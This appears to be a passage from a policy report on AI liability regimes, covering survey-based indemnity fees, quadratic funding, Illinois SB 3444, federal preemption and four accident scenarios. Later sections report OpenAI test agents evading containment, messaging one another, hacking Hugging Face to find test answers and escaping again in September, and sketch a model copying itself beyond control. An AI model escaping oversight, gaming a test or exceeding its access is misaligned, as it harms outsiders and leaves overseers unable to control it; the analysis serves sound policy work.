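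The survey rewards surprisingly common answers because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose AI is equally likely to be risky, in which case half of all experts have seen warning signs, or fairly safe, in which case a fifth have. An expert who has seen a warning sign thinks the risky case more likely and expects 41% of experts to have seen one. An expert who hasn't expects 32%. Those who have seen signs therefore expect their answer to be more common than the group as a whole will predict. If everyone else is honest, such an expert can expect about 0.09 from the first term by telling the truth and about −0.12 by lying. An expert who has seen no signs also does better by telling the truth.

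Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning each respondent's best choice is to be honest if the others are. The result assumes that respondents start with the same expectations and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. It also assumes many respondents, although later versions work with two or three. Lehmann adds that models of this kind assume respondents don't care how anyone uses their answers.

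Experts on AI risk fit these assumptions badly. They disagree about the basic likelihood of a catastrophe, and many care a lot about what the government does with their answers. Even experts who don't work for a developer could exaggerate the risk to slow AI development down, or play it down to speed development up.

Honesty is also only one of the possible equilibria. If everyone chose the same answer and predicted that everyone would, each would score zero, which is the average score when everyone is honest.

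*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to training language models, repeats two conditions that Prelec said would weaken the reward for honesty. The first is that people already know how common each answer is. Trout would forbid participants from surveying experts themselves just before the official survey, but other people publish such surveys, and his paper cites one of thousands of AI researchers. The second is that people give the same answer for different reasons. Trout's proposal to ask about each kind of disaster separately should reduce that problem.

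### What experiments have found

In the largest of these tests, Frank and colleagues asked people online to flip a coin five times and report the results. Each reported head earned one cent, so people had a small reason to lie. The researchers told 1,822 of them that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would receive 50 cents. They did not tell another 2,032 people about the assessment or the bonus.

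Lehmann reviews two other experiments with a known benchmark. Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would donate, and Barrage and Lee asked students to vote on donating to a public good. In both, people were more generous when the money was hypothetical.

| Experiment | Measure | Without the method | With the method | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | Coin flips reported as tails | 43% | 47% | 50% |
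| Weaver and Prelec | Share of earnings people would donate | 77% | 47% | 44% |
| Barrage and Lee | Students voting to donate | 81% | 66% | 40% |

People moved towards the honest answer in all three, but by very different amounts. In Barrage and Lee's experiment, the method worked only on women and people new to such studies. A separate study using questions about health, well-being and language skills found no difference between people paid by the method and people paid a flat fee.

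Lehmann argues that most of these experiments tested the effect of telling people that honesty would pay, because the researchers didn't explain the scoring and people believed them. A second experiment by Frank and colleagues, with dice, supports this interpretation. They showed some people the scores for each answer and only told others that they were being scored. Both groups were more honest than people without the method, but seeing the scores made no significant further difference. However, in a single experiment, Weaver and Prelec found that people became more accurate when they saw their scores without any claim about honesty.

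A developer with billions of dollars at stake would study the formula, and an experiment by Gao and colleagues on peer prediction, a closely related method, suggests that it could be gamed. The players saw exactly what each combination of answers would earn, and over repeated rounds they soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. People who received a flat fee were more truthful.

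Newer experiments on simpler methods are more encouraging. In 2025 Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested peer betting, in which people bet on one another's answers, and explained the rewards in full. Participants guessed which of two boxes was correct, and could do a dull task to earn a clue. Those who bet on their peers did more of these tasks than people paid a flat fee, but fewer than people who bet on the true answer. In a second study, peer betting led to a 10% increase in people admitting they had broken infection-control guidance. However, another 2025 study found that a very similar method had no effect on honesty.

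Atanasov and colleagues, also in 2025, studied forecasts of unlikely events, which are closer to what Trout needs. People scored against a combination of other people's forecasts were more accurate than those with no such incentive, and about as accurate as those scored against actual outcomes. A government might do better with this approach than with the Bayesian Truth Serum, because respondents can understand it. Lehmann concludes that nobody should use these methods in policy yet, since the evidence is sparse and weak.

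### Honest answers can be wrong

The Bayesian Truth Serum compares experts' answers with one another, not with the truth, so it can reward a mistake that many experts share. Averaging the answers doesn't remove a shared mistake either. If 100 experts make independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is a tenth of one expert's. But if half the variance in their errors comes from a common source, the average's typical error is 71% of one expert's, and surveying 1,000 experts would hardly reduce it. A large common error is likely because experts on frontier AI rely on the same few safety tests and the same developers' reports.

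Better data would help more than a larger survey. CSIS calls its proposed database of AI incidents the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on. Survey respondents could also use the database, though mainly to judge smaller risks.

The agency would also have to turn the answers into one number. The Bayesian Truth Serum works only with a fixed set of answers, such as ranges of probability. Suppose that in the example above, "below 1%" stands for a risk of 0.5% and "above 1%" for a risk of 2%. For a $900 billion disaster, the fee would be $4.5 billion using the majority's answer (0.5%), $9.9 billion using the average (1.1%) and $18 billion using the highest-scoring answer (2%). Trout does not specify which the government should use, and the choice could affect the fee more than a few dishonest answers would.

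### Developers gain from low estimates

Trout accepts that developers have a reason to understate the risk and will expect other developers to do so. He would make sure that the great majority of respondents were independent experts, which should limit the effect of low answers. If one respondent in ten answered zero and the fee followed the average, the fee would be 10% too low, and the social cost in the running example would rise only from 6 to 6.01. Finding enough independent experts may be as hard for the agency as it would be for courts.

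Trout also suggests much larger payouts, so that a developer would lose more by lying than it saved on its fee. Suppose 200 people respond, the agency averages their answers, and the correct fee is $6 billion. A developer that answered zero would lower the fee by about 0.5%, or $30 million. In the example with the warning signs, lying lowers an expert's score by about 0.2 points, so it would be unprofitable only if each point were worth more than about $150 million. At $150 million a point, a score of −0.22 would cost a respondent $33 million.

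No university researcher would take part on those terms. The government could use the high rate only for developers, or use the median answer, which a single respondent can barely change. The median seems better because it makes lying less useful without requiring such large payments.

Trout's alternative is to leave out a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee. Developers would still pay less if they all understated the risk, but each would gain by giving higher estimates, because these would raise only its competitors' fees. Trout compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which people who would benefit from cooperating each have a reason not to.

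This would remove one reason to lie but leave another, because a developer that can raise its rivals' costs has an incentive to exaggerate. Nothing ensures that exaggeration by some developers will cancel out understatement by others. Developers might also cooperate after all, since there are only a handful of them and a company that gave high estimates one year could expect its rivals to do the same to it the next. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers, but companies can settle into giving each other low estimates without any agreement for a whistleblower to reveal.

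### A fee that follows compute

Trout faults the old nuclear indemnity fees for depending on a plant's size instead of its safety. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, and in his sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of it. If the fee depended only on that estimate, two developers training models with equal effective compute would pay the same fee, even if one had excellent security and the other had none.

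Such a fee would still discourage large training runs of little value, as an insurance premium based on size would. It would also give developers a shared interest in research that convinces experts large models have become safer. But it has the same flaw that Trout found in the nuclear fees.

Trout does refer to each developer's "individualized" fee, so he may intend the survey to ask about companies separately. This would fix the flaw only if the respondents knew how careful each company was. Outside experts usually don't know the details of a developer's security or internal testing. Its rivals may know something, but they would have a reason to exaggerate. The developer knows the most, but Trout's plan for dealing with conflicts of interest could exclude its estimate. That would make the fee harder to manipulate but less informed about the developer's care.

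It would be more practical to ask experts about precautions instead of companies. They could estimate the risk from a model of a certain size with and without, for example, strong protection against theft. Inspectors would then check which precautions each developer had taken and look up the fee, much as insurers in Michigan charged according to the age and construction of a fuel tank. Developers could lower their fees by taking more care during the year, without waiting for the next survey. But the government would need the inspectors that Trout hoped to avoid, and developers would get no credit for a new kind of precaution until the survey included it.

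Charging for each training run also leaves out decisions made after training. A developer can make a finished model much more dangerous by publishing it or by giving it access to important systems. A separate fee for publishing a model would cover the first of these decisions.

### The result in the running example

Suppose each developer does one training run, and the government takes over all its liability in return for a fee. If the fee equals the true expected harm and falls as the developer takes more care, both kinds of developer choose the ideal amount of care. A lower-harm developer spends $1 billion on care and pays a fee of $2 billion. A higher-harm developer spends $5 billion and pays $6 billion. The average social cost is $6 billion, the lowest possible.

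| How the fee reflects the risk | Care by lower-harm developers | Care by higher-harm developers | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of its true size | 0 | 2 | 7.75 |
| Half its true size | 0.4 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Correctly | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Twice its true size | 1.8 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Four times its true size | 3 | 11 | 7.75 |
| Ignores care | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. The fee does better than the uniform care requirement, which gives 7, if experts estimate the risk at between about a third and nearly three times its true size. It does better than lawsuits that always succeed, which give 9, if the estimate is between about a seventh and six times the true size. Estimates outside this wider range are quite possible for a catastrophe that has never happened.

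Like an insurance premium, the fee also gives overconfident developers a reason to take care. Even a developer that thought its models were harmless would spend the ideal amount on care if its fee fell by as much as that care reduced expected harm.

A fee that ignores care gives 16, the worst result in the example, for the same reason as full insurance at a flat price.

The government can avoid much of this danger by indemnifying only the harm above a developer's assets of 100 and leaving the developer liable for harm up to that amount. If lawsuits always succeed, a fee that ignores care gives 9 instead of 16. A fee that responds to care but reflects only a quarter of the remaining risk gives about 6.7 instead of 7.75. Trout's paper does not include such a retention, but the scheme would be much safer with one, at least until the government knew how well the survey worked.

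### Disasters that no government could pay for

Trout concedes that an indemnity is worth little against a threat to human survival. Smaller catastrophes could also cost more than a government can pay. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone.

Only the fee can work against such disasters. Its advantage over lawsuits is that a government can refuse to let a training run begin until the developer has paid, whereas a court cannot collect damages after human extinction. But the amount is hard to choose. If the agency valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to the fee for a single run, and a one-in-ten-million chance would add $8 billion. A wealthy developer might pay $8 billion, but $80 billion would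 stop almost any run, and no survey can reliably tell such small probabilities apart.

At that point the fee is an erratic substitute for a ban. Weitzman argued for fixed limits where a small error could be disastrous, and his argument applies strongly here, so it would be better to decide openly whether to allow the run. The fee is better suited to disasters that insurers couldn't cover but that a country could survive and pay for.

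### Quadratic funding of safety research

Because developers are reluctant to pay for safety research that also helps their rivals, Trout would use some of the fees to match what they contribute. Under quadratic funding, the total that a project receives is:

(Σ√c)²

Here c is each contributor's gift. The formula adds the square roots of the gifts and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. Public money covers the difference between that total and the gifts. If four developers each give $25 million, the square roots (in millions of dollars) are 5 each and sum to 20, so the project receives 20² = $400 million, of which $300 million is public money. If one developer gives $100 million, the total is 10² = $100 million, so the project receives no public money.

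The formula favours projects that several developers find useful. With four equal gifts, an extra dollar from one developer raises the total by about four dollars, so a developer that expects a quarter of the benefit has reason to keep giving until another dollar of research is worth less than a dollar to the group. Officials do not have to judge which projects are best, although Trout would keep minimal vetting.

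The method is easy to abuse. A project funded by a single $100 million contribution would get no public match, but if the developer split that money evenly among four subsidiaries and had each contribute its share, the project would get $300 million of public money. Because so few companies are involved, officials could probably catch this fraud by checking who owns each contributor.

Collusion would be harder to stop. Suppose four developers each want to spend $100 million on a project that helps only themselves. If each funds its own, the projects receive $400 million in total and no match. If each instead gives $25 million to each of the four projects, every project receives $400 million. The developers spend the same amount but gain $1.2 billion of public money. Their agreement would look just like real enthusiasm for one another's research. The government could limit the match for each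 project and require the winners to publish their results, which would make purely private projects less attractive.

Developers might also avoid research that could reveal new dangers, because the findings might raise everyone's fees. The government should reserve some of the money for independent researchers whose projects developers don't choose. Trout himself calls for more tests of quadratic funding.

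Spending the fees on research also has a drawback, because the same money can't be used to compensate victims. If eight developers in the running example take ideal care, they pay 28 in fees, which equals the harm the government can expect to pay for. If it spends the 28 on research, taxpayers will have to compensate the victims of any disaster. This doesn't weaken developers' incentive to take care, provided they don't get their own fees back.

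### Later work on a federal backstop

Trout has since moved closer to conventional insurance. In 2024 he wanted the government to deal with developers directly, but in 2026 Trout and colleagues described a layered scheme like the nuclear one. In return for covering the top layer, the government could demand security measures, greater transparency or contributions to the cost. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models, such as tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons. Private evaluators could not produce these scores, which could be as useful in an expert survey as in setting insurers' prices. Trout and colleagues leave a full design to a later paper.

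The pricing problem remains unsolved. In his 2025 article, Trout wrote that a backstop could work like a Pigouvian tax if designed well, but could create severe moral hazard if designed badly. He suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might help the government set prices, but thought they needed considerable work. They would also have the problem that the Bayesian Truth Serum was meant to avoid, because nobody could collect the winnings from a bet that the world will end. Markets might still help with smaller events, such as the number of serious AI incidents next year.

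In an undated call for researchers at MATS, a research training programme, Trout says the critical challenge is forecasting losses well enough to charge risk-based premiums. He plans to adapt prediction markets and peer prediction for disasters costing more than about $10 billion. He also wants to compare a government that sets prices carefully but requires no extra security with one that requires security but doesn't try to price the risk. If the forecasting fails, the second approach would at least avoid giving developers false price signals.

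The Treasury's annual survey of insurers' possible terrorism losses shows one way to keep answers confidential. A private firm collects the estimates and passes them on without names, according to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. A similar intermediary could collect answers about AI risk and pay the respondents, so officials would never see any one developer's estimate. The agency could run the survey for several years before charging anyone, and check the answers about common incidents against what happened.

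Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials are already calling for a government liability backstop. A backstop without an accurate fee would be easier to design and more attractive to developers, but Trout warns that a badly designed one would simply subsidize AI companies.

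## Combining the regimes, tested on four kinds of accident

A developer may face lawsuits, safety rules and an insurer's conditions all at once, and each can change how well the others work. For example, a clear safety rule makes negligence easier to prove, and a law that protects developers from lawsuits leaves their insurers with no liability to price.

### Breaking rules and obeying them

In many American states, breaking a law meant to prevent a particular kind of harm can count as negligence in itself. A lawsuit filed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 uses a statute differently. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) accuses OpenAI of violating California's anti-hacking law and so of engaging in an unlawful business practice. The complaint also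 cites AB 316, a California law that bars the defence that an AI system acted on its own.

It is harder to decide how much protection from lawsuits developers should get for obeying the rules. With complete protection, they would have no reason to do more than the rules require, but with none, they might never know how much care was enough.

*Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) models when regulation should fully protect companies from lawsuits. In the model, a regulator first decides which companies need to take extra precautions, and both regulators and courts make mistakes. Companies that the regulator has cleared should be immune if the activity would benefit society even when a dangerous company took no precautions. Otherwise they should remain liable, but for smaller damages. The paper suggests that immunity might suit vaccines but not aircraft.

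In the running example, a higher-harm developer that takes no care causes expected harm of $36 billion. If that developer's work were worth $40 billion to society, immunity for cleared developers would be better under the model, while reduced damages would be better if it were worth $30 billion. But the model leaves out companies that cannot pay, so it fits ordinary accidents better than catastrophes.

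Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give another reason to combine rules with negligence. A company that is only slightly unsure how much care a court will require tends to take too much, because a little extra care removes the danger of losing in court. A company that is very unsure may take too little, because even expensive precautions may not satisfy the court.

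A lower-harm developer in the running example may spend too much or too little on care, depending on what it thinks a court will require. The ideal amount is $1 billion. If the court is equally likely to require $0.5 billion or $1.5 billion, the developer does best by spending $1.5 billion. If the court is equally likely to require nothing or $3 billion, the developer spends only about $0.4 billion and accepts the chance of losing in court. A rule that required $1 billion beforehand would correct the underspending, but it would correct the overspending only if compliance were also a defence in court.

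Kolstad and his co-authors conclude that a rule used alongside negligence should require less care than a rule used alone, which is close to Shavell's result on joint use. Their argument doesn't apply to strict liability, where a developer doesn't have to guess a standard of care. They also assume that the regulator knows roughly how much care is right.

### The Illinois liability shield

In February 2026, State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would protect developers from lawsuits over the largest harms. Cutinello, a reporter for The Daily Line, called it an OpenAI initiative.

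Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a "critical harm" is one in which a frontier model helps to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it and that had no meaningful human intervention. A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it had:

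- not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- published a report on the model's risks when it released it.

The protocol would have to describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds and precautions, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, even if the models did not pass. The whole law would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

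The bill would protect developers from claims of ordinary carelessness only when the harm was very large. A careless developer could owe $900 million for an accident that did $900 million of damage, and nothing for a similar one that did $1 billion. The bill also takes the opposite approach to autonomy from California's AB 316, because a lack of human involvement could help a developer qualify for protection.

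Still, a shield can encourage care if developers must meet demanding conditions to earn it. Suppose that, without a shield, they face strict liability in the running example and every victim wins. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Condition for the shield | Care by every developer | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|
| No shield available | 1 | 9 |
| Follow a protocol that requires no spending | 0 | 16 |
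| The same, but courts treat spending below 0.5 as reckless | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Follow an official protocol that requires slightly less than 3 | 3 | 7 |

As with a negligence standard, developers will follow any protocol that costs them less than 3. An official protocol could therefore improve on lawsuits, but SB 3444 would let developers write their own protocols.

OpenAI said it supported the bill as part of a consistent safety framework across the states, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The Secure AI Project, which also opposed the bill, said 90% of people it polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). The poll is weak evidence of opinion on this bill,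 because the bill would protect companies only under certain conditions.

The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 without a floor vote, according to the General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. It will expire when the legislature's term ends in January unless lawmakers revive it.

Illinois instead adopted SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that large frontier developers will need annual outside audits from 2028, and that the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under an amendment described in Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability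 bill* (2026), the law gives private citizens no new right to sue, but that does not take away their existing right to sue for negligence.

### When federal law displaces state law

A federal law can override state safety rules and still leave tort law in place. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but it preserved laws that apply to everyone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws through an executive order and a proposed agency statement, neither of which is a statute.

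Other drafts would also change liability. The Trump America AI Act, which Senator Marsha Blackburn released in draft in March, would create new federal grounds for suing AI developers while preserving the states' common law (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). A separate Senate draft would create a federal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

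Federal approval of a product can also block lawsuits over it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device protected its maker from claims under state tort law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court refused to give drug makers similar protection. Congress could avoid years of similar disputes over AI by stating explicitly whether approval of a model blocks lawsuits.

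In the running example, if a federal rule requires $3 billion in spending, lawsuits don't lead to any additional care, so the only effect of blocking them is that victims lose compensation. If the rule requires only $0.5 billion, blocking lawsuits raises the average social cost from $9 billion to about $11.2 billion.

States can also respond faster than Congress. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, criticised a proposed three-year ban on certain state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The technology industry responds that companies need consistent rules across the country. A federal minimum that let states go further would address Fiefia's concern more than the industry's.

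### Incident reports as data for insurers

Mandatory incident reports help insurers only if insurers can see them. Under California's SB 53, developers send their reports to the state's emergency services office (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*).

In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegation, and most of the incidents may not have been successful attacks. If the allegation is true, an insurer relying on the public count would have underestimated the frequency of such incidents by a factor of about three.

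Lawsuits can make this problem worse, because a developer that reports an incident may be giving its opponents evidence. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's complaint that California had singled it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. A legislature could stop plaintiffs from using an incident report filed promptly as evidence of negligence, while still letting them prove the same facts in other ways. Settlements can also keep insurers from learning an accident's cause because, as Dattani and his co-authors observe, a settlement usually replaces an expert investigation.

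### How the ranking changes

The table roughly ranks the five regimes for four kinds of accident. The regime ranked 1 would probably do the most to make the developer more careful beforehand. The ranking assumes that officials enforce the rules, and that insurers and the indemnity scheme try to charge less for safer conduct.

| Accident | Tort law alone | Command-and-control rules | Performance standard | Compulsory insurance | Public indemnity |
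|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes during testing | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A criminal builds a weapon with a published model | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| A faulty model harms thousands of companies | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Loss of control destroys courts and insurers | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

### An agent that escapes during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. LASST's complaint says about 700 agents took part (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

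According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this behavior was. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

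The threat of lawsuits did not prevent the breach. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* argues that negligence probably fits better than the federal hacking law, which requires intent, because OpenAI chose to switch off safeguards and an outsider suffered. But Hugging Face did not sue, and its chief executive instead asked for full disclosure and $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

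LASST is seeking a court order but no damages. California is seeking an order and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, each defendant would owe $1.75 million. Punitive damages for near misses could be much larger. If an escape like this had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, damages equal to the expected harm would be $100 million.

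Command-and-control rules come first here because the useful precautions are fairly clear. A simple duty to isolate models would not be enough, since OpenAI was already trying to do that. California alleges that another agent escaped in September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The company detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours until people intervened. A rule requiring an automatic stop would address that failure. The rule would have to cover internal work, since OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the July breach.

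An insurer might have paid nothing for the breach, because the loss was probably smaller than a large developer's retention. But as Weil points out, the same failures could lead to much worse accidents, so an insurer that also covered catastrophes would have good reason to demand the developer's incident records and insist on better containment.

A performance standard could require developers to show that their models can't escape, but each realistic test would give a capable model another chance to escape. The indemnity comes last because most experts setting the fee would not have known about the events in May. After the breach, they might raise the fee for both careful and careless developers.

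### A weapon built with a published model

Suppose a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. A criminal removes its safeguards and uses it to build a biological weapon that kills 200 people. The developer could have tested the model for this danger before publishing it, but afterwards the criminal can run it on a private computer where nobody else can monitor it.

AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. A developer that had only published a model would have had no such activity to report, and an order to halt the model would achieve little once people had copies. The best time to act is therefore before publication. A licensing authority could refuse permission if the evidence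 of safety was poor. A performance standard would also help, but a developer that passed an imperfect test could still publish.

The indemnity ranks above insurance in this case because victims may be unable to prove which model the criminal used. Suppose publishing the model creates a 1% chance of a $50 billion attack, and victims could prove the connection one time in ten. Even if the developer could pay in full, its expected damages would be only $50 million, and an insurance premium based on liability would be about the same. A government fee based on the full expected harm would be $500 million. However, victims might still receive nothing if the government had taken over only the liability they could prove.

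SB 3444 would cover this attack, so a developer that met the bill's conditions would owe nothing unless it had been at least reckless. None of the five regimes would do much about a model published in a country with no such rules.

### One faulty model at thousands of companies

Suppose an update makes a model misread invoices, and 10,000 companies lose $20,000 each, or $200 million in total. Each company sees only the errors in its own invoices, but the developer, or an insurer that receives many similar claims, may notice the pattern.

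Compulsory insurance works best here. Small errors happen often enough for insurers to count them, and private insurers might cover $200 million even though one fault produces all the claims at once. An insurer can compare models' error rates, charge more for unreliable ones and require developers to test updates on a few customers first.

Lawsuits work less well. If bringing a case costs $50,000, no company will sue alone over a $20,000 loss. The companies could sue together, but many would have accepted a contract that limits the developer's liability to a year's fees. If each had paid $5,000, the developer would owe at most $50 million, a quarter of the harm, and its insurer would be exposed to only that quarter. Blackburn's draft would make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, which could make both lawsuits and insurance more effective.

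A performance standard works almost as well as insurance because regulators can measure how often the model makes mistakes in ordinary use. Publishing the results would also help customers choose a reliable model. But regulators would find it hard to set a single acceptable error rate, since a mistake that is annoying in an invoice could be dangerous in a hospital.

Command-and-control rules fall from first to fourth because officials are unlikely to know which precautions would prevent errors in thousands of different businesses. Officials could still require developers to warn customers promptly. The loss is too small for a disaster indemnity and would fall outside SB 3444, which would protect many developers from liability for the weapon attack but not for these modest losses.

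### Loss of control

In the last case, a model copies itself beyond its developer's reach, and the damage destroys the financial and legal systems. Nobody can sue, no insurer can pay, and the government cannot honour an indemnity. The developer may have seen warning signs, as OpenAI did in May, but nobody can be sure beforehand that they point to a disaster on this scale.

Lawsuits and insurance can help only if the precautions they encourage against smaller accidents also prevent loss of control. Suppose a higher-harm developer that takes no care has a 1% chance of losing control of its AI, and care reduces that risk in the same proportion as the risk of other disasters. Lawsuits alone would lead the developer to spend $1 billion on care, lowering the chance to 0.5%. Insurance of $300 billion, with premiums based on the developer's care, would lead it to spend $3 billion, lowering the chance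 to 0.25%. If preventing loss of control requires different precautions, the chance could stay at 1% under either regime.

Some plaintiffs are asking courts to act before any such disaster. On November 12, a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. After that request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). The pause may have had more to do with the July breach than with the lawsuit.

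A court order of this kind resembles a command-and-control rule because it doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay. But it binds only the companies in the case, and a judge would have to use unfair competition and public nuisance law to decide how dangerous future models are. A licensing authority could cover every developer and employ its own experts.

The ranking is the same as for the weapon, again because victims are unlikely to collect damages. A performance standard or an indemnity fee might stop some dangerous models, despite the weaknesses of safety tests and experts' estimates. A power to halt models works only while people can still shut them down. In July, OpenAI took about ten days to identify its own agents as the attackers after they first used stolen Hugging Face credentials. A model that was spreading could do a great deal in ten days, so for this kind of accident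 approval before training is more useful than a power to intervene later.
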